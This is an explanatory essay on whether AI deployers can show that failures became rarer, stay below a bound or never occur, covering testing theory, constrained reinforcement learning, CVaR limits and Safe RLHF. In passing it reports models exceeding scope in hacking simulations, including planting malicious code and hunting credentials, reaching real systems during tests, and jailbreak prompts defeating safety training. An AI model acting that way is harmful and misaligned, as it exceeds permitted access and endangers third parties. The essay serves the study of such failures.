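# Reducing the frequency of bad AI behavior versus demonstrating its absence

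## Three claims a deployer can make about bad behavior

AI systems sometimes do things that the people responsible for them want to prevent, such as when a chatbot explains how to make a poison or a coding agent deletes files nobody asked it to touch. Developers can make the behavior rarer and measure the drop, which is routine in machine learning, where training raises or lowers averages. Or they can try to show that the behavior never happens, or happens less often than a stated rate, using tools from program verification and statistics that predate modern AI.

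A deployer, the company or agency that puts a system in front of users, can make three claims about failures. A failure is one instance of the behavior the deployer wants to prevent, and the failure rate is the probability of a failure per request or other stated unit. A rate-reduction claim is that failures are rarer than before, or rarer than in a comparison system. An upper-bound claim is that the failure rate is below a given number, with a stated confidence. An absence claim is that failures cannot occur under stated assumptions. Deployers tend to use the word "safe" for all three in press releases, which is a problem because quite different evidence would refute each claim.

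### What would refute each claim

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for that model, makes a claim that is almost entirely about rate reduction. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, replayed the final turn of each with Astra and with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and checked the results with an automated monitor. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehavior and Sol 73 times. If the two models were equally prone to it, a difference this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such comparisons, so the reduction is probably real for tasks of this kind. To refute the claim, someone would have to rerun the comparison and find Astra no better. One more serious failure would not refute it, because OpenAI already reports 34 flags for Astra.

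The same data, 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, would support an upper-bound claim that the rate for such tasks is below roughly one in 1,200, at 95 percent confidence. A single new failure would not refute this claim either, but 100 flags in the next 54,218 tasks would. Kaur (2026) stresses in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that comparing two models is a separate problem from bounding one model's rate. Detecting a halved rate can take more than ten times as many prompts as bounding a single model's rate.

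An absence claim is the most fragile, because one failure under its stated assumptions refutes it. Failures that occur when the assumptions do not hold leave the claim technically true but useless in practice. For example, a model in a test environment with no internet connection cannot reach a real system, whatever it tries. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment online. It was still true that an isolated model could not reach real systems, but this gave no protection because the environment was not isolated.

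### Policy, reward, cost, inputs and specification

Some of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. A policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, by which an agent chooses its actions. For a chatbot, the policy turns the conversation so far into probabilities for the possible replies. The reward is a number for how well the agent did, and training adjusts the policy to increase it. A cost is a separate number for harm. For a self-driving car, the reward might measure prompt arrival, while the cost is 1 for every trip on which the car hits someone. Keeping the two numbers separate matters because, in a single total, enough prompt arrivals could outweigh a collision.

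A failure rate has no meaning without a distribution of inputs, which is the mix of requests or situations a system meets and how often each occurs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. OpenAI reports that when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs, with actions such as planting malicious code in other people's software. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A few words in the instructions thus changed the same model's failure rate by a factor of 30. Kaur concludes that a harm rate is a property of the model together with the test procedure, the scoring rule and the way the testers draw their inputs, rather than of the model alone.

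A deployer also needs to state whether it is counting prompts or individual answers, since users receive individual answers. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, which counted 4 bad cases among 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and readers can't work out from the published numbers how many of those answers were bad.

A specification, finally, is a precise statement of what counts as a failure. OpenAI's monitor flagged behavior as serious if "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to" it. A grader can use that instruction, but it is hard to turn into a formula to prove theorems about. The choice of specification can also reverse a result. Flags for credential searching (hunting for passwords and access keys) were more frequent for Astra than for Sol, so a deployer who worries mainly about stolen passwords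 would see the same experiment as bad news.

### Why presence is easier to show than absence

If F(x) means "the system fails on input x", then a single failing input proves ∃x F(x), "there is an input on which it fails". Proving ∀x ¬F(x), "it fails on no input", requires either testing every input or making an argument that covers them all. A billion tests without a failure do not prove it on their own if any input remains untested.

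The classic statement of this asymmetry is by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ...". In the notes, the line is the corollary of a worked example. Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications (about 18 quadrillion), at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible sample is a negligible fraction of the total and may miss whole classes of critical cases. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box therefore cannot convincingly demonstrate that it is correct. Doing so requires reasoning from the circuit's structure, as proof methods do.

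Dijkstra said the same thing in October 1969 at the NATO conference in Rome, whose proceedings Buxton and Randell edited as *Software Engineering Techniques* (1970). The mailing-list post *CbyC and unit testing* reprints the exchange. The computer scientist Alan Perlis had argued that the real problem was finding the right test cases, and that a number of these, properly studied, would be enough. The two positions are closer than they sound. If a programmer knows which inputs the program treats alike, each such class needs only one test. But that knowledge comes from studying the program's internal structure, and in a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra himself recommended using that structure to show that if certain cases work, all the others must.

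Dijkstra demands correctness on every input, even though the circuit will perform almost none of the 2⁵⁴ multiplications in its lifetime, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform and because programmers want to write "the product" without thinking about particular numbers. A deployer who does know roughly which inputs will come, and how often, can weight the cases by their frequency and make an upper-bound claim without showing correctness on all of them. If attackers are searching for the worst input, the deployer can't rely on those frequencies, and Dijkstra's case for correctness on every input applies again.

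Testing can sometimes show the absence of bugs, as the programmer Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has a finite set of inputs, passing a test on every one proves it correct. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs, so at 20 microseconds each, the complete test takes just over a second. Testing only some inputs can also show that there are no bugs on those inputs, provided the function always gives the same output for the same input.

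This exception is of little use for language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts that are ten tokens long. Most deployed models also generate their answers partly at random, so one safe answer to a prompt does not show that every answer to it will be safe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to the same prompts and found that prompts that nearly always drew a refusal occasionally drew usable instructions for something dangerous.

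Astra's record shows that a clean result, meaning a test with no observed failure, is weak evidence about the next test. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol very hard hacking puzzles and planted a tempting shortcut outside the permitted target. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4 percent of runs at its highest effort setting, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI adds that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. That caveat was warranted, since the 60 out-of-scope runs that the UK institute counted came from the same model in a different simulation.

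### Ten million requests a day

Suppose a model answers 10 million requests a day and fails on one in 10,000, or 1,000 a day. The deployer retrains the model and adds a filter, which lowers the rate to one in a million. This is a hundredfold improvement, much larger than the halving that OpenAI measured for Astra, but the model still fails 10 times a day.

Those 10 failures are an average, so some days will have fewer. The chance of a day with none is 0.999999^10,000,000, which is about e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000, so the deployer can expect one such day in sixty years. Dijkstra used the same formula for large programs. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability pᴺ, so when N is large, p has to be extremely close to 1 for the program to have a reasonable chance of being correct.

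| Failure rate | Expected failures a day | Chance of a day with none | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | effectively zero | effectively zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 1 in 22,000 | effectively zero |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 90% | effectively zero |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.001 | 99.9% | 69% |

The chances of a clean day or year assume that failures are independent, which is not quite right. If users share a prompt that triggers failures, the failures will come in bursts with quieter days in between. The average of 10 a day does not depend on that assumption.

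The figure of 10 million is realistic. Jones and colleagues estimate that deployed language models receive billions of queries a day, while evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands. A test of 1,000 requests drawn from the model's ordinary traffic would show no bad behavior about 90 percent of the time before the hundredfold improvement and 99.9 percent of the time after it, so the test would be of little use for distinguishing the two versions. Dorman and Gillman (2026) conclude more generally, in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, that events almost impossible to see in testing will occur with some regularity once the public is using a model.

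### When one failure is too many

Whether 10 failures a day is a good result depends on what they are. If the model gives 10 people the wrong opening hours for a museum, little harm is done and the deployer can apologize. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behavior over long periods counts. More precisely, let ρ be the most damage a single decision can do, and k the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on what went wrong. The situation is low-stakes when ρ times k, the total damage possible before a correction, is small compared with everything at stake. Under that condition, a falling failure rate is the right goal for a deployer, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Christiano notes that things could still go badly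 wrong through many small steps if people do not understand what the system is doing.

At the other end, *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as a failure so harmful that nobody would accept it "even a single time". One example is a car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. An episode counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in circumstances it ought to have been able to handle. Without this condition, no claim of absence could hold, because a pedestrian can step out in front of any car. Christiano also describes a method that would work in principle, which is to run the agent in every possible environment before each episode, add any catastrophe to its training data as a punished example, and repeat until none turns up. But the computation needed to search every possible environment grows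 exponentially, which is the same problem as with Dijkstra's multiplier on a much larger scale.

The hundredfold improvement cuts the expected number of failures from 1,000 a day to 10, which is a large gain where harms simply add up. It helps very little where a single failure is a disaster, because the chance of at least one failure on a given day falls only from practically 100 percent to 99.995 percent.

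For a deployer in that position, a low enough upper bound on the failure rate would do in place of a claim of absence. But at 10 million requests a day, a 95 percent chance of a year without a failure requires a failure rate of about one in 71 billion. A test set of a few thousand prompts is far too small to support a bound that low.

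## The case for making failures rarer

Most deployers can't hope to show a failure rate of one in 71 billion, but the hundredfold reduction from 1,000 failures a day to 10 prevents about 360,000 a year. A deployer who waited for proof that failures cannot occur would let those 360,000 happen every year, and might never get the proof.

Anything useful also carries some risk. A chatbot could avoid ever explaining how to make a poison by refusing every request, but as Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safe RLHF*, a refusal can count as safe and still not help the person who asked. A deployer who decides to offer something useful therefore has to choose how much risk to accept for how much benefit.

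Reducing a rate also takes much less knowledge than proving an absence. Engineers can make a robot's collisions rarer by letting it act, counting the collisions and adjusting its policy. To prove that it never hits anything, they need a model of the robot and its surroundings that covers everything that could happen. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, note that many real problems have no simulator that is accurate enough. A shield also needs an accurate model of the environment, because it blocks any action after which the model predicts that safety can no longer be maintained. According to McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, methods of this kind require strict assumptions, such as prior knowledge of how the environment works or a safe policy to start from. A chatbot's environment includes everything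 its users might type, and nobody has a model of that.

The drawback of learning by trial and error is that the agent has to make errors to learn from them. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot strictly respect a safety limit while it explores. Developers therefore try to have the failures happen in a simulator, or in front of paid raters, before they release the system to the public.

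### A limit on expected cost

The standard mathematical form of this approach is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step t, the agent observes the state sₜ of its environment and chooses an action aₜ. It receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ) and a cost c(sₜ, aₜ), and the environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. One run from start to finish is an episode. The problem is to find the policy π that does the following:

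maximize E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here E is the average over all episodes the policy could produce, and d is the cost limit. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. Without the second line, this would be an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

The meaning of the limit d depends on how the designer defines the cost. If every step in a dangerous area has a cost of 1, then (ignoring the discount) d = 25 allows an average of 25 such steps per episode. If an episode has a cost of 1 when it contains a failure and 0 when it doesn't, the expected cost is the failure rate, and d = 0.001 allows one failed episode in a thousand. A limit of zero allows no failures, so it belongs with the methods for ruling them out.

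In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the designer states how much harm is acceptable, and training finds the penalty that keeps harm to that level. If the designer instead subtracted a fixed penalty for harm from the reward, they would have to choose its size in advance. Too small a penalty would make the agent reckless, and too large a penalty would make it useless.

### How a multiplier raises the price of cost

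Training usually finds that penalty with a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which acts as a price on cost. Let J_R(π) be the policy's expected reward and J_C(π) its expected cost. The two lines of the CMDP then become one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Training adjusts the policy to increase L and adjusts λ, which cannot go below zero, to reduce L. When the cost is above the limit, J_C(π) − d is positive, so λ must rise to reduce L. When the cost is below the limit, λ falls.

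Suppose a delivery robot passes 40 corners each shift and can cut any of them. Cutting a corner causes one unit of harm on average and earns a reward, with the rewards spread evenly from 0 to 8 points across the 40 corners. The limit is 10 units of harm a shift.

1. Training starts with λ = 0. Cost has no price, so the robot learns to cut all 40 corners.
2. Since 40 is above the limit, λ rises. At λ = 2, a corner that gains less than 2 points is no longer worth cutting, and the robot cuts 30.
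3. The cost is still too high, so λ keeps rising. At λ = 4 the robot cuts 20 corners, and at λ = 6 it cuts 10, which is exactly the limit.
4. If λ overshoots to 7, the robot cuts only 5 corners. The cost is now below the limit, so λ falls again.

λ settles at 6, a number the designer didn't have to know. In practice, training alternates between small changes to the policy and to λ, and neural networks estimate the future reward and cost of each action.

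Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that this isn't guaranteed to end at the limit when the policy is a neural network. They measured costs in PointGoal1, a simulation in which a robot drives to a goal among hazards, with a cost limit of 25. Two agents they trained with multipliers averaged costs of 47 and 48, nearly twice the limit. A third agent, trained with a different method, Constrained Policy Optimization, averaged 19, but its reward was 2.9, against more than 25 for the other two. The cost limit in a CMDP is thus a target for training, and someone still has to measure whether the finished policy meets it.

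### Safe RLHF

Developers commonly tune chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters have trouble choosing when a prompt asks for something harmful, as in Dai and colleagues' example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete answer is more helpful but a refusal is more harmless, so a rater who can express only one preference has to combine two judgments into one.

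Safe RLHF separates helpfulness from harmlessness. Raters mark an answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then rank pairs of answers separately on each quality. This split raised agreement between raters from 62 percent on a single overall preference to 69 percent on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model, whose score is meant to be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

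Dai and colleagues start with a strict goal: the cost of every answer to every prompt must be at most zero. If the cost model were perfect, a chatbot that met this condition would never give a harmful answer. But reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about all possible answers, so they limit the average cost instead, requiring E[C] + d ≤ 0, where C is the cost of an answer and d is a safety margin. A later paper, *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), describes this limit on expected cost as a relaxation of a limit on the outputs themselves, adopted to make the problem feasible.

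This average is also looser than the one in the robot example, because the costs can be negative. Suppose 90 answers out of 100 are harmless, with a cost of −2 each, and 10 are harmful, with a cost of +10 each. The average is −0.8, which meets a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is harmful. The policy could lower the average further by making its harmless answers more harmless, without removing any harmful ones.

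Dai and colleagues used the method to train Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, over three rounds, and added prompts found by red-teaming in the second and third. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that raters marked as harmful fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent, a factor of about 22, and raters also preferred the final model's answers for helpfulness. The moving multiplier contributed to these gains. When the researchers tried seven fixed penalties instead, very high and very low ones improved one goal at the expense of the other, and moderate ones improved both goals by less than the multiplier did.

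The 2.45 percent failure rate was measured on evaluation prompts, many of them written to provoke harm, so ordinary use would probably give a lower rate and determined attackers a higher one. The cost model also makes errors. It correctly classified only about 86 percent of test answers as safe or unsafe, so training can meet the limit on the cost model's scores while people still object to some of the answers it scores as safe.

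### A fixed penalty above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, published a variant in October 2025 that drops the moving multiplier. The training process maximizes

J_R(π) − λ · max(0, J_C(π) − d)

with λ held constant. Below the limit, cost has no price at all, and above it every extra unit costs λ. For the delivery robot, any fixed price above 6 now gives the right result. The robot cuts the 10 most rewarding corners for free and stops, because the eleventh would gain less than 6 points and cost more. An ordinary fixed price of 7, charged from the first unit, would have made it stop at 5.

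They also prove a bound. If no reward is larger than R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, then the best policy under this objective has an expected cost of at most d + ε. The reasoning is short when rewards run from 0 to R_max. A policy that keeps to the limit scores at least 0. A policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε pays a penalty of more than R_max, so its total is negative and it cannot be the best one. (If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the same argument needs a penalty twice as large.)

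The theorem guarantees less than the word "certifiable" in the title implies. It applies to the policy with the highest possible score, which training a large network may not find. Pandit and colleagues also use a moderate λ that they chose by experiment, without reference to R_max. They say that their objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", because a limit on every possible answer would make the optimization brittle. The bound therefore applies to average cost, and individual answers can exceed the limit.

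Their other change is to train the cost model only on safe-or-unsafe labels. Safe RLHF also trains its cost model on comparisons between answers, and k answers to one prompt produce k safety labels but k(k−1)/2 comparisons. As k grows, the comparisons outweigh the labels, and a harmless answer can get a bad score because raters compared it with even more harmless ones. The older model also reacts to alarming words. It rated one answer unsafe, with a score of 0.80, for telling a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and that a character should call a locksmith. The new model gave the same answer 0.05.

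On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a chatbot's safety training, the new chatbot gave 14 unsafe answers and the Safe RLHF chatbot gave 98. The scores came from the new cost model, which had also guided the new chatbot's training, so the comparison favors the new chatbot. Human judges saw a smaller difference. Of 1,172 prompts, they found the new chatbot less harmful on 677, the older one on 455, and the two equal on 40. Human experts reviewed 898 of the new chatbot's answers that the new cost model had rated safe, and judged 56 of them, about 6 percent, unsafe.

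### What an average leaves out

Even when training meets the limit exactly and the cost is measured perfectly, a limit on the average allows individual episodes to exceed it. Yang and colleagues show how often this can happen in a very small CMDP. An episode has two steps, and at each step the agent either moves, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stays still, for neither. The cost limit is 1.95 per episode. Lagrangian training produces a policy that moves with probability about 0.9 at each step, for an average cost of 1.8. Even after a first move, the expected total is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, still below the limit. But the agent moves twice with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which brings the cost to 2, so about 81 percent of episodes exceed the limit.

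A better optimizer would make this worse. The policy with the highest reward under the limit moves with probability 0.975 at each step. Its average cost exactly meets the limit of 1.95, but its cost exceeds the limit in 0.975², or about 95 percent, of episodes.

In this example each excess is tiny, 2 instead of 1.95, but the average can also hide large ones. Tetteh and Fleming describe a policy with no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its average cost of 10 is far below a limit of 25, yet one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit. The multiplier depends only on the gap between the average and the limit, so it is the same for two policies with the same average, however differently their costs are spread across episodes.

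Limiting the average cost works for some harms and not others. If cost is measured in minutes of delay, and a hundred minutes are a hundred times as bad as one, the average is the right thing to limit, however the minutes are spread across episodes. It is also right when each failed episode has a cost of 1 and every other episode 0, because the average is then the failure rate. The average is inadequate when a large cost in one episode is worse than the same total spread over many. A robot that crushes one person does more harm than one that brushes against a hundred, even if a force sensor records the same total.

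### Limiting the worst outcomes

One remedy is to apply the limit to the worst episodes only. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst given fraction of outcomes. If α is the fraction and F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes does not exceed, then

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

With 100 test episodes, this is the average of the ten worst when α = 0.1 and the average of all 100 when α = 1.

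Suppose that a catastrophe has a harm score of 1,000, every other episode scores zero, and the limit is 15. If p is the probability of a catastrophe, the mean score is 1,000p, so a limit on the mean allows p up to 0.015, or about one catastrophe in 67 episodes. The same limit is stricter when it applies to the mean of the worst tenth of episodes. All the catastrophes fall in that tenth, where they are ten times as frequent, so the mean there is 10,000p and the limit allows p up to only 0.0015, or about one catastrophe in 667 episodes.

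In this simple case, lowering the limit on the mean to 1.5 would have had the same effect. The two limits differ when small costs are common. A policy that has a cost of exactly 10 in every episode breaks a mean limit of 1.5 but meets a limit of 15 on the worst tenth, because the cost there is also 10. A CVaR limit can therefore tightly restrict rare disasters while allowing steady minor costs, which suits a deployer who cares mainly about disasters.

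Shrinking the fraction α makes the limit proportionally stricter. The limit allows p up to 15α/1,000, which is 0.00015 when α = 0.01. As α approaches zero, so does the permitted probability. If catastrophes can happen at all, a small enough worst fraction consists only of catastrophes and averages 1,000, so in the extreme a limit on CVaR becomes an absence claim.

Training can't go that far, because it has to estimate the average from episodes the agent has run. The worst tenth of 1,000 episodes is 100 episodes, but the worst thousandth is just one. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) shows that the variance of such estimates, relative to the size of what they estimate, grows in proportion to 1/(αN), where N is the number of episodes. In the catastrophe example, a failure rate of one in 71 billion would require an α of about one in a billion, and a billion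 episodes would include only one from that worst fraction.

### A robot among hazards

Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of limit in a navigation test. A simulated robot on a flat map had to reach a goal while avoiding a hazardous area, and each step inside that area incurred a penalty of 1. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the penalty limit was 15. They trained each agent three times from different random starts, for three million steps each time, and tested each resulting policy 100 times. The table shows averages over each agent's 300 runs.

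| What the limit of 15 applied to | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no limit) | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| The mean | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| The worst 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| The worst 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| The worst 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The agent with a limit on its mean cost met that limit, averaging 14.3. But its worst 30 runs averaged 141.8, more than nine times the limit, and accounted for about 99 percent of its total cost. In the other 270 runs it hardly touched the hazard. Those 30 runs were also much worse than the worst tenth of runs by the agent with no limit, which took the shortest route to the goal. Judged by average cost alone, the limited agent would still have looked like an improvement.

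The agent with a limit on the average of its worst tenth of runs kept that average at 14.3. It stayed well away from the hazard and earned the lowest reward of the five agents. Yang and colleagues add that it still exceeded the limit in rare runs, which a limit on an average allows.

The experiment is small, and the kind of limit probably doesn't explain all the differences. Each agent had only three trained policies, so one poor policy could have produced most of the 30 worst runs. A limit on the worst 90 percent is nearly the same as a limit on the mean, yet the agent with that limit had less than a third of the average cost and twice the reward, so something else in the training must have helped it.

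One such difference is how the agents estimate cost. Computing CVaR directly from long sample runs takes a lot of computation, so Yang and colleagues use neural networks to estimate the mean and variance of future cost and assume that cost follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Under that assumption, the CVaR of the worst tenth is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations.

The formula assumes a bell curve, which catastrophes don't follow. With a 0.0015 probability of a catastrophe that costs 1,000, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation 38.7. The formula then overestimates the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, giving 69 instead of 15. But it greatly underestimates the average of the worst 0.15 percent, which consists entirely of catastrophes, giving about 127 instead of 1,000. Tangri and Calliess found the same kind of underestimate in two simulated tasks, where their trained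 agents exceeded the cost limit 30,000 and 2 million times as often as a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would predict.

### Better estimates of the tail

Newer methods do not assume a bell curve. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with very large observations. Under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold follow one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distributions. The method fits such a curve to the episodes whose cost is above average and keeps a high quantile of it below the limit. It also replays the most extreme episodes more often during training, since agents encounter few of them and finding more can be risky or expensive. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) likewise extrapolates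 from less extreme losses to the far tail when extreme ones are scarce. These methods probably describe the tail better than a bell curve does, but they assume that the worst outcomes follow the same pattern as less extreme ones.

Tangri and Calliess avoid assuming any particular curve. Their limit applies to the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a stated amount ℓ, which in their experiments must be at most 2 percent. They use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

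P(cost ≥ μ + k) ≤ σ²/(σ² + k²)

Lowering the right-hand side to 0.02 requires k = 7σ, so the training target is an average cost seven standard deviations below ℓ. Because the estimate uses every episode rather than only the worst few, it stays steady even for small probabilities, as long as most episodes have a measurable cost.

In three simulated tasks with 30 training runs each, the resulting agents exceeded ℓ in 0.2, 1.1 and 1.6 percent of episodes on average. Every run met the 2 percent target in one task, but only 87 percent did in the other two. No rival method did better, but the caution reduced the agents' reward. In the task where every run met the target, a four-legged robot had to run fast on a limited battery. It earned a reward of 81, while an older method earned 203 and exceeded ℓ in 3 percent of episodes.

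### When the task has no good safe option

Making an agent safer sometimes reduces its reward, but an agent can also lose reward and remain unsafe. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard methods on three navigation tasks, again with a limit of 25. In every case, the worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. They then tried four kinds of stronger constraint on PointGoal1, including multipliers that respond to the worst recent episodes instead of the average. As the penalties grew, the reward collapsed toward zero, but the worst tenth never fell below about 130.

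The tail was much easier to control in four other tasks, where simulated bodies had to move forward without breaking a speed limit. One tail-based method kept the worst tenth within the limit in every training run on three of the tasks and in four out of five runs on the fourth, while earning a high reward. Tail-based methods weren't necessary, since an ordinary limit on the mean also produced a safe tail in single training runs when Tetteh and Fleming set it lower.

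They suggest that control is possible when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A running robot can always stay a little below the speed limit and still cover ground. A robot that has to cross a field of hazards may have no such option. In one of the navigation tasks, only 7 percent of test episodes were safe and earned a high reward. The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best, because all the successes came from speed-limit tasks and all the failures from navigation tasks, which differ in other ways too. If it is right, a stricter limit can't produce safe behavior when the task offers no reliable way to be both safe and rewarded. The designer would have to change the task, for example by removing hazards or giving the robot better sensors.

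Cautious agents sometimes fail to find a good safe option. McCarthy and colleagues built a maze with a short path, where a guard occasionally appears and causes a very high cost, and a long path with a fixed, acceptable cost. An agent with a limit on its mean cost took the short path. An agent trained with Yang and colleagues' CVaR-limited method should have taken the long path, but it took neither and never reached the goal, probably because it overestimated the long path's cost and stopped exploring. When McCarthy and colleagues had the agent explore using optimistic estimates of reward and cost wherever it was uncertain, it learned to take the long path.

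### Tails in language models

Similar limits work on chatbots, with modest gains so far. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of RLHF that, for each prompt, improves the average score of the worst fraction of sampled answers. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares the whole distribution of harmfulness scores with that of the chatbot before safety training, and can give extra weight to the worst answers. With one such weighting, called CVaR, a small model gave unsafe answers to 3 percent of test prompts, compared with 7 percent after ordinary Safe RLHF and 45 percent before either treatment. Its answers were less helpful than those of ordinary Safe RLHF.

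The CVaR-weighted model gave fewer unsafe answers than the Safe RLHF model, even though its average cost was higher. Safe RLHF had lowered the average partly by making harmless answers score as even more harmless, which is possible because costs can be negative. This is some evidence that average cost is the wrong thing to limit when the deployer cares about the number of failures.

This scoring used the same cost model that had guided the training. A different AI model judged responses to a separate set of hostile prompts and rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 29 percent of them, more harmful on 25 percent and equal on the rest. That lead is smaller than the variation between training runs.

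### The claims that training supports by itself

Training of this kind can support a rate-reduction claim if someone compares the system before and after training on the same inputs. The fall from 53.08 to 2.45 percent under Safe RLHF is good evidence that the final model gives fewer harmful answers to similar prompts. But anyone making such a claim has to state which measure fell. In the hazard test, the agent with a limit on the mean had a lower average cost than the agent without a limit but a much higher cost in its worst tenth, so a deployer could truthfully report it as safer or as more dangerous, depending on the measure.

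Training with a cost limit does not support an upper-bound claim, even though the limit looks like one. A deployer who trains with a limit of one failure in 1,000 episodes cannot justify reporting that rate, because training can miss its target by a factor of two, as it did in PointGoal1. Training also favors policies whose estimated cost is low, and some of those estimates are low by luck, so figures from training tend to understate the true cost. The deployer needs a statistical check on fresh data. Some successors to Safe RLHF move in this direction. For example, HC-RLHF replaces the limit on expected cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

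Very rare failures are hard to train away, because training can only penalize failures that have occurred or that can be extrapolated from those that have. The three million steps in the hazard test amount to 3,000 full-length episodes. A catastrophe with a probability of 0.0015 per episode would occur four or five times in those episodes, which provides a few examples to learn from. One with a probability of one in a million would most likely not occur at all. The training data would then be the same whether the policy avoided the catastrophe or had merely not run into it yet.

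A claim that failures are absent is even harder to support, and optimizing under a positive cost limit works against it. When taking risks earns extra reward, the best policy takes them until it reaches the limit, as the two-step agent does when it moves with probability 0.975. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 episodes and failures come from shortcuts that earn extra reward, a perfectly trained agent will fail at that rate.

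## The case for ruling failures out

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) argues that a positive cost limit is the wrong requirement when each failure means a robot crushing someone, because there is no meaningful notion of an acceptable amount of failure in such cases.

Ruling failures out also removes the problem of scale, because if no single request can lead to a failure, no number of requests can. A deployer with a sound proof of this doesn't need to know the number or mix of requests in advance, and attackers won't find a bad input however long they search. The proof also covers untested inputs, which is why Dijkstra wanted one.

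A proof covers only a mathematical description of a system, so someone still has to make sure that the real system matches it.

### A cost limit of zero

The smallest step in this direction is to keep the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) and set its limit on expected cost to zero. If costs are never negative, this turns a limit on an average into a ban on individual failures. To see why, let X be the total discounted cost of an episode:

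X = Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)

If violations have probability zero, then X is zero with probability 1, and so its average is zero. For the other direction, Markov's inequality holds for any quantity that is never negative and any ε > 0:

P(X ≥ ε) ≤ E[X]/ε

If E[X] = 0, the right-hand side is zero for every ε > 0, so X is zero with probability 1. X is a sum of nonnegative costs weighted by positive discount factors γᵗ, so it can be zero only if every cost is zero. An expected cost of zero is therefore equivalent to a violation probability of zero.

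Negative costs, such as those of harmless answers in Safe RLHF, break the argument, because they can cancel positive ones.

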